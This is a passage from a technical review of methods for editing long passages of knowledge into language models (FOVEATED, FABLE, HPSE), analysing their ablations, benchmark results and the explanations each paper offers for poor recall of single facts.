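| COIN\* | 74.8 → 77.4 | 59.7 → 56.2 |
| FT-M | 78.3 → 78.2 | 60.8 → 57.4 |
| μKE | 72.6 → 76.9 | 51.6 → 53.5 |
| UnKE | 71.6 → 73.6 | 54.7 → 51.9 |

FOVEATED repaired some of the damage that three of the five editors did to Qwen2.5, but it made four of them worse on Llama3.1. Much of the loss for FT-M and COIN\* on Llama3.1 comes from CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. FT-M's score there fell from 62.6 to 54.0.

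### Which part of the method does the work

In ablations on part of UnKEBench with Qwen2.5, almost all of the gain disappeared without the shifts. On single facts, FT-M alone scored 20.8, FT-M with FOVEATED's objective but no shifts scored 21.0, and the full method scored 25.1. Without shifts, FOVEATED's objective is mathematically identical to FT-M's, so the 0.2 difference is noise. For μKE, the two-stage design without shifts raised the score only from 24.6 to 25.1, compared with 29.5 for the full method.

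Passage recall depends on the second stage. When Wu and colleagues left it out, μKE's passage recall dropped from 99.9 to 40.1. Reversing the two stages left recall of single facts almost the same, at 29.1, but cut passage recall to 48.9.

Shifting queries and keys together, as Li and colleagues do, helped less than shifting keys alone. FT-M reached only 22.1 and μKE 26.8. This is possibly because a joint shift moves an earlier sentence without changing the distances between its words. Shifting only the keys also slightly distorts those distances, which changes the model's representation of the sentence as well as how far away it appears.

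Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the shifts. The results for FT-M are hard to reconcile with the idea that it works by removing context. The second column below is calculated from the normal distribution, and the other columns are their measurements.

| $\sigma$ | Blocks that stay in place | Passage recall | Passage recall, paraphrased question | Single facts, ROUGE-L | Single facts, Hit Rate |
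|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100.0 | 81.2 | 21.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 100.0 | 89.3 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| 1 (default) | 38% | 99.4 | 84.6 | 25.1 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 83.9 | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 56.2 | 48.9 | 26.3 | 20.8 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, about two thirds of the blocks don't move and nearly all the others move by one position, so the earlier text must still be almost as useful as before. Yet this setting produces most of the gain and beats the default on every measure. The collapse in passage recall confirms that larger shifts disrupt the context far more, but they add only about one point on single facts.

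If helpful context had been keeping the model from learning the facts, disrupting that context more should have helped the model learn more. Very large shifts may do harm that cancels some of the benefit. But the pattern looks more like the effect of training with a little noise, which discourages a model from fitting one exact input. Wu and colleagues point out that their formula connects to older work on this kind of noise. A useful control would add equally small noise somewhere unrelated to context, such as the hidden states of the target sentence.

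### Early facts gain at least as much as late ones

If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on where a fact appears in the passage. The first fact follows only the editing question, so it should look only slightly easier during training than it is. Late facts have the most text before them, so they should gain the most from a remedy that weakens that text's influence.

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of about 6 points on the fifth and later questions. They describe this as comparable to the gain on the second to fourth, and conclude that the method still works when the preceding context is long. The comparison leaves out the first question. Averaging their published coverage scores over all 30 combinations gives the following:

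| Question | Without FOVEATED | With FOVEATED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.1 | 69.8 | 8.7 |
| Second | 57.3 | 63.2 | 5.9 |
| Third | 51.7 | 57.4 | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 48.3 | 53.9 | 5.6 |
| Fifth | 44.9 | 50.6 | 5.8 |

The first question gains the most and the others gain about equally, so scores still decline with position. Between the first question and the fifth, they fall by 16 points without FOVEATED and by 19 with it, or by 26 and 27 per cent of the first question's score. Ceiling effects can't explain this pattern, since they would limit gains on the early questions, which have the highest scores.

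FOVEATED also shifts the editing question, which may explain some of the extra gain on early facts. Even the first sentence therefore trains with its context disturbed, so the model may depend less on the exact form of the question. The large gains on paraphrased questions fit this explanation. Shifting only the earlier sentences, and not the question's keys, would separate the two effects.

The scoring could also favour early facts. Wu and colleagues cut off each answer after 30 tokens, so a model reciting the passage would be stopped before it reached the late ones. They don't report how often models recited the passage, so it's unclear whether FOVEATED made recitation more or less common.

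FOVEATED's success therefore supports the remedy more than the explanation behind it. Shifting the keys clearly helps models recall single facts. But if underestimated difficulty were the main cause of the positional decline, a method designed to correct the underestimate should have reduced the decline.

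## Third explanation: the model learns to recite the passage without holding its facts

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to where in the model an edit takes effect. In their view, editors such as UnKE and AnyEdit teach the model to produce one long text in response to one question, and they build this link in layers that shape wording. The separate facts never enter the earlier layers, which the model relies on to answer other questions, so it can recite the passage but not use the facts in it.

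The proposed remedy, FABLE, generates questions and answers from the passage, writes the answers into early layers, and then writes the passage one layer higher. Models recall far more individual facts after FABLE than after UnKE or AnyEdit, but most of the improvement seems to come from the generated questions rather than from the use of separate layers.

### Facts in early layers, wording in later ones

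This explanation builds on the account Deng and colleagues used for UnKE, in which layers 1 to 7 compress a question into the hidden state of its last token and the remaining layers turn that state into an answer. Earlier work had found that the hidden state often already contains the answer by the later layers, which mainly make the model more confident in it.

Wang and colleagues divide the first group again, assigning single facts to layers 1 to 6 and the organisation of those facts into a text to layer 7. They argue that a later layer can amplify what it receives but can't correct it, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

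They don't test this by looking for the facts inside edited models. UnKE changes only layer 7, so it adds no facts to layers 4 to 6, but their absence there doesn't by itself explain why recall fails.

Some evidence comes from moving the edit. Deng and colleagues ran UnKE at different layers of Llama2-7B, and measured both passage recall and the accuracy of answers about single facts:

| Layer edited | Passage, ROUGE-L | Single facts, accuracy |
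|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.6 | 40.4 |
| 7 | 98.7 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 85.4 | 39.7 |
| 11 | 74.9 | 27.3 |
| 12 | 63.6 | 22.8 |

Moving the edit from layer 7 to layer 10 lowered passage recall by 13 points but accuracy on single facts by only 3. If early layers held facts and later ones handled wording, accuracy on facts should have fallen first. In a separate test with MEMIT, the choice of layers made little difference, and Deng and colleagues concluded that models store knowledge across the whole network. FABLE extends their method but assumes a much stricter division between layers for facts and layers for wording.

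Fine-tuning results also fit this explanation poorly. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned layer 21 of Llama3-8B, which is far above the layers that supposedly store facts. Their model still recalled far more single facts than one edited with UnKE at layer 7.

Even a successful edit at an early layer wouldn't prove that the model normally stores facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the general point that an edit can work at a given place even if that place is neither necessary nor the best choice.

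The account also doesn't explain why recall falls with a fact's position in the passage. If an edit puts none of the facts where the model needs them, the first should be as hard to recall as the last. Wang and colleagues don't report FABLE's scores by position, so it's unclear whether their remedy removes the decline.

### Generating questions from the passage

FABLE needs a question and a short answer for each fact. GPT-4o produces them in four steps:

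1. A program splits the passage into sentences and drops very short ones. GPT-4o then writes several questions about each remaining sentence, using names instead of pronouns.
2. GPT-4o answers each question from the whole passage.
3. The pipeline keeps the pairs whose answers come mainly from the sentence in question. If one answer contains another, it keeps the more complete one.
4. GPT-4o rewords the remaining questions, which gives five times as many pairs with the same answers.

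For the sentence "He also worked as a cardiologist", a generated question might be "What did Marek Edelman do in medicine?" The question names Edelman, so the question and its answer make sense without the rest of the passage, unlike the sentence.

### Writing the answers into layers 4 to 6

The first stage adapts a procedure from MEMIT, whose two halves *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) calls optimisation and spread. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, FABLE takes the hidden state $h$ of the question's last token at layer 6. Gradient descent then finds the shift that makes the answer most likely:

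$$
\delta = \arg\min_{\delta'} \big[-\log P(a \mid q;\; h \to h+\delta')\big].
$$

The arrow means that the model runs with the shifted state in place of the original, with its weights still unchanged. For the question about Edelman's medical work, $\delta$ is a list of several thousand numbers that makes "cardiologist" the likely answer.

In the second half, the editor changes the weights so that the model produces this shift itself. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spread the change over several layers because earlier work had linked smaller weight changes to greater robustness. With layers 4, 5 and 6, their procedure would go as follows:

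1. Change layer 4 to supply a third of the shift.
2. Run the model again, measure how much of the shift is still missing at layer 6, and change layer 5 to supply half of that.
3. Measure again, and change layer 6 to supply the rest.

Each layer then contributes about a third. The repeated measurement matters because a change in one layer alters the input to all later ones.

FABLE uses the same divisors of 3, 2 and 1, but retrains each layer by gradient descent, where MEMIT solves for the new weights directly. At layer $l$, it minimises

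$$
\sum_i \Big\lVert \hat h^{\,l}_{i,n} - h^{\,l}_{i,n} - \frac{\delta_i}{7-l}\Big\rVert^2
+ \sum_i\sum_{j<n} \big\lVert \hat h^{\,l}_{i,j} - h^{\,l}_{i,j}\big\rVert^2
+ \sum_k\sum_j \big\lVert \hat h^{\,l}_{d_k,j} - h^{\,l}_{d_k,j}\big\rVert^2.
$$

Here, $h$ is a state before the edit and $\hat h$ is the same state after it, $i$ runs over the generated questions, and $n$ is the last token of each question. The first term moves the state at the last token. The second keeps the states at the question's other tokens unchanged, and the third does the same for 20 unrelated texts $d_k$ from an instruction dataset. FABLE does not edit layers 1 to 3 because Wang and colleagues think the earliest layers mainly handle syntax.

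The formula divides the edit unequally among the three layers. It sets the total shift in the state to a third of $\delta$ at layer 4, half of $\delta$ at layer 5 and all of $\delta$ at layer 6. If each change carries forward intact, the layers contribute 33, 17 and 50 per cent of the final shift. The split probably matters little, since editing layer 6 alone worked just as well.

The choice of token matters more. When Wang and colleagues shifted the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, as MEMIT does, instead of at the last token of the question, the Hit Rate on single facts fell from 53.3 to 42.4. They suspect that facts about the same subject then interfere with each other. For example, "Where did Marek Edelman work?" and "Where did Marek Edelman study?" are identical through "Edelman", so the hidden state there is the same for both, but each question would need a different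 shift. The hidden state at the last token of the question can reflect the whole question.

### Adding the passage in layer 7

The second stage is an UnKE edit on the full passage, with an added term that penalises any change in layer 7's output for the generated questions:

$$
\sum_i\sum_{j\le n} \big\lVert \hat h^{\,7}_{i,j} - h^{\,7}_{i,j}\big\rVert^2.
$$

Layers 4 to 6 stay fixed during this stage, so the passage can't overwrite what they hold. It could still interfere with the answers as they pass through layer 7. This term is meant to prevent that interference.

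Learning the facts in the first stage also makes the passage easier to learn. On Llama3-8B, the average probability of the passage's text reached 0.9 after about 10 optimisation steps, compared with about 15 without the first stage. Learning the passage, however, gives the model little access to the facts.

### What FABLE improved

FABLE had the highest Hit Rate on single facts for both models on all three parts of UnFine, the benchmark that tests passages and their single facts separately. Each cell gives AnyEdit's score, then FABLE's.

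| Model and source of passages | Passage, ROUGE-L | Single facts, Hit Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, UnKEBench | 90.3 → 97.8 | 23.7 → 53.3 |
| Llama3-8B, CounterFact | 95.0 → 98.4 | 38.9 → 66.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MQuAKE | 93.8 → 96.6 | 36.6 → 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UnKEBench | 92.0 → 97.4 | 17.6 → 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 90.8 → 97.6 | 32.3 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 90.3 → 97.0 | 31.6 → 42.1 |

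The Hit Rate rises by about 29 points on Llama3 but only 11 on Qwen2.5, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Qwen2.5 still misses more than half of the key phrases on every part. After FABLE, Llama3 correctly names both orchestras that performed Kathy Saltzman's work, but Qwen2.5 names the Los Angeles Philharmonic instead of the London Symphony Orchestra.

The comparison also leaves out some strong baselines. The only fine-tuning baseline is FT-L, which scored 13.4 on passage recall with Llama3 on UnKEBench, below the unedited model's 22.7. The model edited with FT-L never learned the passage, so its low score on single facts means little.

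LoRA changes all layers at once and has no separate stage for facts, yet it did better in tests by Wu and colleagues. On the same version of Qwen2.5 and the same benchmark, but with no generated questions to train on, it had a Hit Rate of 61.4 on CounterFact and 58.2 on MQuAKE, about 16 to 20 points above FABLE. Their test prompts may have helped, since UnKE also scored 8 and 3 points higher in their tests than in those of Wang and colleagues, but that accounts for less than half of the gap.

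Wu and colleagues did not run FABLE themselves, because its generated questions give it training material that the other editors lack.

### Do the questions or the layers do the work?

Wang and colleagues ran several ablations with Llama3 on UnKEBench. In the most important one, they gave UnKE and AnyEdit the same generated questions and answers as FABLE.

| Editor | Passage, ROUGE-L | Single facts, Hit Rate |
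|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 93.4 | 20.6 |
| UnKE with generated questions | 92.1 | 54.1 |
| AnyEdit | 90.3 | 23.7 |
| AnyEdit with generated questions | 17.7 | 41.3 |
| FABLE | 97.8 | 53.3 |
| FABLE without the first stage | 94.9 | 7.6 |
| FABLE without the second stage | 9.1 | 55.0 |
| FABLE, facts in layer 4 only | 98.8 | 52.1 |
| FABLE, facts in layer 6 only | 96.7 | 53.7 |
| FABLE, a fifth as many questions | 98.8 | 46.9 |
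| FABLE, twice as many questions | 92.2 | 53.8 |

With the questions, UnKE's recall of single facts rises from 20.6 to 54.1, as high as FABLE's. UnKE changes only layer 7, which is supposed to handle wording, so the facts evidently don't need to go into earlier layers. Wang and colleagues write that the questions improve UnKE's recall of single facts slightly and that FABLE's gains come mainly from the method itself, but UnKE's increase is large and matches FABLE's entire gain.

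FABLE's advantage is in passage recall, where it scores 97.8 against UnKE's 92.1. The added questions lower UnKE's score by only 1.3 points, so most of the gap is an improvement on UnKE rather than protection from the damage the questions cause. AnyEdit's passage recall, however, collapses when the questions are added.

Separate layers probably help because the short answers and the long passage no longer compete for the same weights. But when Wang and colleagues doubled the number of questions, FABLE's passage recall still fell to 92.2, about the same as UnKE's with the normal number, while recall of single facts barely improved.

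Wu and colleagues tested the opposite combination, separate layers without generated questions. Without FOVEATED's position shifts, their two-stage version of μKE raised Qwen2.5's Hit Rate only from 15.7 to 17.9. The model and base editor differ from those in FABLE's ablations, but the result again suggests that the layered design does little for single facts.

The Hit Rate drops to 7.6 without the first stage, which seems to show the opposite, but plain UnKE also lacks that stage and scores 20.6. The drop probably comes from the penalty added to the second stage. Without the first stage, this penalty keeps layer 7's output for the generated questions close to that of the unedited model, which in effect trains the model not to change its answers to them. Plain UnKE is therefore a better baseline for judging what the first stage adds.

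Without the second stage, recall of single facts rises slightly, although Wang and colleagues describe it as falling. Passage recall drops to 9.1, lower than before any edit. A model trained only on short answers may give a short answer to the editing question too, which would score very low against a full passage.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) also raises doubts about keeping facts and text apart. It compares training on a mix of the two with training on them in two stages. Mixed training gave the model more shared parameters, and fact recall depended mainly on these. UnKE with generated questions is closer to mixed training, and it recalls facts no worse than FABLE.

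Training on generated question-answer pairs would also help if either of the earlier explanations were right. Each pair presents a fact without the passage before it, so the model can't learn to depend on the passage, and the passage can't make the answer easy to predict. The success of these pairs therefore doesn't favour the layered account over the other two.

### How close the training questions are to the test questions

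The generated questions may closely resemble the test questions. For the CounterFact and MQuAKE parts, GPT-4o wrote both sets from the same passages, with very similar instructions. Both prompts call for varied question words, but not "Who" or "Whose", and discourage yes/no questions.

The training set is also designed to cover every fact. It includes questions about each sentence of reasonable length, with several rewordings, so many test questions probably have a close match in it. Wang and colleagues don't report removing or counting these matches.

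FABLE's training pairs were probably not the test questions themselves. The paper's introduction describes the pairs as coming from UnFine, the test benchmark, but its appendix describes a separate set, and the scores also make direct reuse unlikely. Deng and colleagues used UnKE to teach 64 passages to Llama2-7B at once, and the model reproduced them with a ROUGE-L of 99.5 when given the editing questions. A model edited this way should have little trouble with a few dozen short answers to questions it has seen word for word, yet FABLE's Hit Rate is only 53.3.

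Having the same model write both sets doesn't seem to have inflated the results either. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the test questions for the UnKEBench part, so the gain there should be smaller if FABLE benefited from GPT-4o's way of writing. But that gain is the largest of the three. Compared with the unedited Llama3, the Hit Rate rises by 48 points on UnKEBench, 46 on CounterFact and 40 on MQuAKE.

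Still, because of the overlap, the scores mostly measure performance on tasks close to those used in editing. UnKE trains the model to answer one question with a passage, and FABLE trains it to answer many questions with short facts. This can be enough for a user, since the pipeline can generate questions for any passage. But the results don't show that FABLE makes facts available for questions that nobody anticipated.

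Researchers could check this by generating training questions for only half of the sentences and testing the model on the other half. If writing facts into early layers changes how the model stores the whole passage, recall should also improve for the facts without training questions. If recall improves only for the facts with training questions, FABLE is better understood as a way of preparing answers in advance.

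### One edit at a time

In all their main experiments, Wang and colleagues edit a model on a single passage. They acknowledge that they haven't tested several passages at once or a series of edits, both of which a real system would need. They did try 100 hand-made cases in which two passages give conflicting descriptions of the same subject. The Hit Rate was 49.6 and passage recall 93.0, only a little below the usual scores, but they don't explain which description counts as correct.

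On Llama3, each FABLE edit takes about eleven times as long as an UnKE edit. Each edit in a series would also retrain the same four layers. FABLE's penalties protect the current passage's questions and 20 unrelated texts, but nothing specifically protects the facts from earlier edits.

Editing many passages together could be even harder. UnKE performed well on the original editing questions with 64 passages at a time, but its score on paraphrased questions fell from 77.7 to 60.5. With five distinct questions per passage, FABLE would need 1,600 question–answer pairs for 64 passages. Doubling the pairs for a single passage lowered FABLE's passage recall by more than five points.

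## Fourth explanation: the model practises the fact only in the passage's own words

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of practice. Training on a fixed passage teaches the model to produce each fact only as a continuation of the passage's own text. To answer a user's question, the model has to state the fact in an answer it writes itself, after different words, and the edit never trained it to do that. Paraphrases and generated questions add more contexts, but the model still learns by copying text that someone else wrote in advance.

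This explanation is close to the one by Zhou and colleagues, and the two papers differ mainly in their remedies. Zhou and colleagues shorten the context, whereas Liu and colleagues have the model write about the subject and correct it at every word. Wu and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the one by Liu and colleagues, instead attribute the failure to a weak training signal.

### One model as both teacher and student

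An unedited model can usually answer questions about a passage in its prompt. Self-distillation uses this ability to produce training data. The teacher is the unedited model with the passage in its prompt, and the student is the copy being edited, whose prompt leaves out the passage. Both start from the same weights, so the method doesn't need a larger model.

Suppose the prompt is "Introduce Marek Edelman" and the student has written "Edelman was an activist who also worked as a". Given the passage and this unfinished answer, the teacher assigns "cardiologist" a probability of 90 per cent, while the student assigns it 2 per cent. Training then moves the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens towards the teacher's.

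If the student writes the whole answer, the method is called on-policy self-distillation. With $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for the passage, $y$ for the answer and $P_0$ for the unedited model, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{self}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).
$$

Liu and colleagues keep the teacher frozen. Other versions update the teacher along with the student (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026).

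Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the same arrangement to teach new skills. When a request required a software tool, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right call 42 per cent of the time on its own and 100 per cent of the time with a worked example in its prompt. The predictions of the prompted model, which serves as the teacher, diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. A student that copies this teacher should therefore lose less of what it already knew.

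The order of the two distributions in the KL term matters a lot for facts. The loss above is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, while the reverse KL uses the student's. In the Edelman example, if we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the forward KL pushes "cardiologist" up with a strength of 0.88 and the reverse KL with only 0.12, because the student gives that word very little probability.

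Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, measured the effect with invented facts, using random tables that assign a digit to each pair of digits. A student model trained with reverse KL on its own answers learned few of the new entries. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy from 11 to 54 per cent on Qwen3-4B and from 33 to 94 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forward KL worked best, although they argued for reverse KL on theoretical grounds.

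### Why the model's own answers miss the facts

Liu and colleagues already use forward KL, but on-policy self-distillation brought no consistent gain. It improved recall of single facts but made the edited model worse at covering a whole passage. They attribute this to the student's answers, which tend to go off topic before reaching anything new, and call the problem a coverage failure.

Their example is a passage on the rapper Tyler, the Creator, which lists three albums and three collaborators. Asked to introduce him, the unedited Qwen2.5 starts with a birth name, birth date and birthplace, then moves on to the group Odd Future. The passage covers none of this, so the teacher has little to correct, and the albums never come up. The albums and collaborators are real, and the model may well know them already, so their absence from the answer doesn't show that the model lacks these facts.

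Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reached the same diagnosis in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*. They measured how much the teacher and student disagree at different points in the student's answers. On chemistry questions, the disagreement in the first quarter of an answer was 3.3 times that in the last quarter. Once the student has drifted into generic text, the teacher mostly continues with more generic text.

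But their results also suggest that unaided practice works, but slowly. On questions about recent natural disasters, training on the teacher's answers reached 78 per cent accuracy with about a fifth of the training tokens, and then levelled off. Training on the student's own answers eventually did better. Liu and colleagues allow only 40 weight updates per edit, which is too few to reach that point.

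Tang and Yang found that, for single facts, it made no difference whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. This seems to contradict the coverage account, but their prompts name every table entry the student must look up, so its answer can't avoid the new facts. Each digit is also a separate lookup, and one wrong digit doesn't affect the next. With a prompt such as "Introduce X", the student could much more easily leave out the new facts.

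Other researchers work around the problem differently. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) first trains the student on answers written by the teacher, because starting with the student's own answers made training unstable. *RoCo-ACE* (2026) extracts the facts from a reference answer and trains the student harder on those its answer left out.

### Letting the teacher write some of the words

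The remedy by Liu and colleagues is HPSE, short for hybrid-policy self-editing. The student writes the answer, but the teacher takes over for a single token wherever the student is about to miss something. Let $y^\star$ be the teacher's most likely next token. The teacher writes it if

$$
\log P_0(y^\star \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y^\star \mid x, y_{<t}) > \tau
\quad\text{and}\quad
P_0(y^\star \mid c, x, y_{<t}) > \kappa .
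$$

With the defaults of $\tau = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, the teacher's probability must be above 30 per cent and more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the student's.

| Teacher's probability for $y^\star$ | Student's probability for $y^\star$ | Ratio | Who writes the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 45 | Teacher |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | Student |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | Student, because the teacher is too unsure |

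An edit then goes as follows:

1. Give the student the prompt "Introduce X", and give the teacher the passage.
2. Generate one answer of up to 128 tokens under this rule, always taking the most likely token of whichever model is writing.
3. Update the student's weights eight times on that answer. At every position, including those the student wrote, train it to match the teacher's probabilities.
4. Generate a new answer with the updated student, and repeat for five rounds in total.

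The full loss also keeps ordinary training on the passage, with a weight of $\lambda = 1$:

$$
L_{\text{HPSE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{mixed}} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big) - \lambda \log P_\theta(c \mid x).
$$

HPSE leaves open which weights to change, so Liu and colleagues combine it with both LoRA and FT-M.

The mixed answers follow the passage more closely than the explanation would suggest. The teacher's prompt requires every fact about the subject and forbids adding anything, which encourages answers close to recitation. In the Tyler example, the mixed answer opens with the same nine words as the passage, then lists the albums and the collaborators in the passage's order. The model does practise the facts in new sentences, but mostly in the same order.

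### What the theorem proves

Liu and colleagues prove that mixed answers provide more training on long new facts. Take a fact of $\ell$ tokens. Assume that at each token, once all the earlier ones are in place, the teacher gives the right continuation a probability above $\kappa$ and the student gives it less than $\kappa e^{-\tau}$, which is 4.1 per cent with the default settings. The teacher then writes every token of the fact, so the mixed answer contains all of it. The probability $c_j$ that the student alone produces the first $j$ tokens is a product of $j$ small numbers:

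$$
c_j \le (\kappa e^{-\tau})^j \le e^{-\tau j}.
$$

With $\tau = 2$, the simpler bound $e^{-\tau j}$ limits the student's chance of getting the new tokens right to 13.5 per cent for one token, 1.8 per cent for two and 0.25 per cent, or one answer in 400, for three. The student therefore rarely practises the fourth token in the right place, because it must first get the previous three right. If teacher and student disagree equally at every token, a mixed answer gives at least 4.3 times as much training signal on a five-token fact as the student's own answer, and the advantage grows in proportion to the fact's length.

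Many facts are shorter than this in practice. A fact with only one new token, as "cardiologist" might be, gets the same signal either way, since both kinds of answer are assumed to reach the point where the fact begins. "Taylor Swift" has two words, but the second is easy to predict after the first, so only the first counts as new.

That starting assumption also excludes the failure in the Tyler example. The theorem covers a student that begins to state a fact and gets it wrong, but the student in that example never began to mention the albums. Liu and colleagues also note that the result compares the two methods over a single round with fixed weights and doesn't show how fast either one learns.

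### Results on four models

The table gives scores without and with HPSE. The first two result columns come from UnKEBench, where "whole passage" is the share of statements in a long answer that the passage supports. The last two come from the passage version of MQuAKE.

| Editor and model | Whole passage | Single facts | Direct questions, MQuAKE | Chained questions, MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
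| LoRA, Qwen2.5 | 64.1 → 73.3 | 46.6 → 58.5 | 73.3 → 83.2 | 32.0 → 54.7 |
| LoRA, Qwen3 | 66.3 → 76.0 | 56.1 → 61.4 | 68.3 → 82.8 | 41.3 → 50.0 |
| FT-M, Qwen2.5 | 36.6 → 43.7 | 23.1 → 30.9 | 14.2 → 29.6 | 5.3 → 8.7 |
| FT-M, Qwen3 | 20.7 → 27.0 | 20.5 → 30.0 | 9.4 → 17.8 | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| FT-M, Llama3.1 | 71.8 → 72.5 | 53.6 → 52.1 | 57.9 → 67.5 | 28.7 → 29.3 |
| FT-M, Gemma2 | 29.9 → 36.0 | 19.1 → 23.4 | 14.4 → 25.6 | 1.3 → 5.3 |

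HPSE improves all but one of these scores, and general knowledge on MMLU changes by at most 0.7 points in these six cases. LoRA's large gain on Qwen2.5's chained questions is not typical. Its average gain on chained questions across all four models was 9.9 points, so the gains for Llama3.1 and Gemma2 average only about 4 points. The choice of editor matters more than HPSE does on the two Qwen models, where plain LoRA beats FT-M with HPSE in every column.

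The exception is FT-M on Llama3.1, which loses 1.5 points on single facts. Its diversity score rises from 49.8 to 61.1, so the model probably recites the passage less often. With this judge, a model that recites less can score lower even when its answers improve.

With LoRA, diversity falls slightly on both Qwen models, to 61.5 and 56.7. Recitation probably remains common in these models, although Liu and colleagues describe the edited knowledge as decomposable.

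Some answers marked as correct also add details that are not in the passage. One passage describes Samuel Wells Williams as a film director who won several awards, but names only the Academy Award for Best Director. The model edited with HPSE adds a Golden Globe.

### Why chained questions ask for more

A chained question names only the subject of the first fact, so the model has to supply the later subjects that direct questions would name. In one test, the edits make Christian Science the religion of Louis XV and Ibn Saud the founder of Christian Science. The question is who founded the religion that Louis XV practised. It doesn't mention Christian Science, so the model must recall the first edit and then use its own output as the cue for the second.

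Qwen2.5 edited with plain LoRA gets the religion right, but then names Madame de Valois, a Parisian mystic, as the founder. With most of the other editing methods, the model fails at the first step and answers Catholicism. With HPSE, it writes out both steps and answers Ibn Saud.

Earlier work had already found that edited models can recall facts they fail to combine. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested editing methods on real-world changes. Models edited with any method except fine-tuning recalled the edits almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped sharply on questions that required chaining facts together. Accuracy recovered considerably when the model wrote out the intermediate facts. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited step, the unedited step and the whole chain separately.

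Better direct recall could account for much of the 23-point gain measured for HPSE with LoRA on Qwen2.5 on chains of two to four edits. If the model recalled each edit independently with a probability of 73.3 per cent, it would recall all three edits in a three-step chain 39 per cent of the time. At 83.2 per cent, it would do so 58 per cent of the time, a gain of 18 points. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a new ability to combine facts explains fairly little of the gain.

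On Llama3.1, FT-M gains 9.6 points on direct questions with HPSE but only 0.6 on chained ones, which require combining facts. The difference is starker for COIN\*, which has high direct recall but gets few chains right.

Low scores on chained questions mean little. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 answered 1.1 per cent of direct questions and 6.0 per cent of chained ones, so the chained score can't reflect successful reasoning from the edits. Liu and colleagues ask each chained question in three wordings and count it as solved if any answer contains the right keyword, so a model can get some right by luck. FT-M's rise from 5.3 to 8.7 per cent on the same model is hard to distinguish from such luck.

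### Which part of HPSE does the work

Liu and colleagues removed parts of HPSE in turn, using LoRA on Qwen2.5. The UnKEBench results are for a random subset, so they differ a little from those above.

| Training | Whole passage | Single facts | Direct questions, MQuAKE | Chained questions, MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only (LoRA) | 63.2 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| Student's own answers | 58.5 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 33.3 |
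| Student's own answers, plus passage | 72.5 | 62.6 | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| Mixed answers | 74.0 | 67.1 | 82.1 | 52.0 |
| Mixed answers, plus passage (HPSE) | 75.0 | 62.5 | 83.2 | 54.7 |

The teacher's interventions raise single-fact scores from 56.6 to 67.1 and chained-question scores from 33.3 to 52.0 when training omits the passage loss. With the passage loss, they add nothing on single facts and 3.4 points on chained questions. Either the interventions or the passage loss seems to be enough to get the new facts into the student's answers. Once a few updates on the passage have taught the student a fact, it can start to mention that fact without the teacher's help in the next round.

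Adding the passage loss to mixed answers lowers single-fact recall by 4.6 points. The explanation would predict this drop if training on the passage ties facts back to its wording. Varying $\tau$ gives similar, tentative evidence. Single-fact recall is 56.1 at $\tau = 0.5$, where the teacher intervenes most, and rises to 57.8, 62.5 and 64.3 as $\tau$ increases to 1, 2 and 4. Recall therefore improves, up to a point, as the student writes more for itself. These comparisons use about 100 edits each, and Liu and colleagues give no standard errors.

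The share of tokens written by the teacher fell from 26.8 per cent in the first round to 1.7 per cent within three rounds. Talaei and colleagues, whose rule switches to the teacher when the two sets of probabilities differ enough, saw a similar fall, from as much as 43 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues take the fall in the teacher's interventions as a sign that the student has quickly absorbed the new knowledge. The threshold makes this a weaker sign than it looks, because a teacher that is 90 per cent sure stops intervening once the student is about 12 per cent sure. The interventions are also counted in answers to the editing prompt, not in answers to questions about single facts.

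Liu and colleagues didn't train a student on answers written entirely by the teacher. That comparison would test the explanation more directly, because it would separate the benefit of the model's own words from the benefit of any words other than the passage's. Talaei and colleagues ran it on chemistry questions with Qwen2.5-7B. Training on teacher-written answers gave 65 per cent accuracy, student-written ones 71 and mixed ones 73.5. Mixed answers also harmed general abilities least, with an average loss of 1.4 points, against 4.5 for student-written answers and about 6.6 for teacher-written ones. However, chemistry questions test a skill as much as new facts, and Tang and Yang found that student-written text helps with combining steps but not with single facts.

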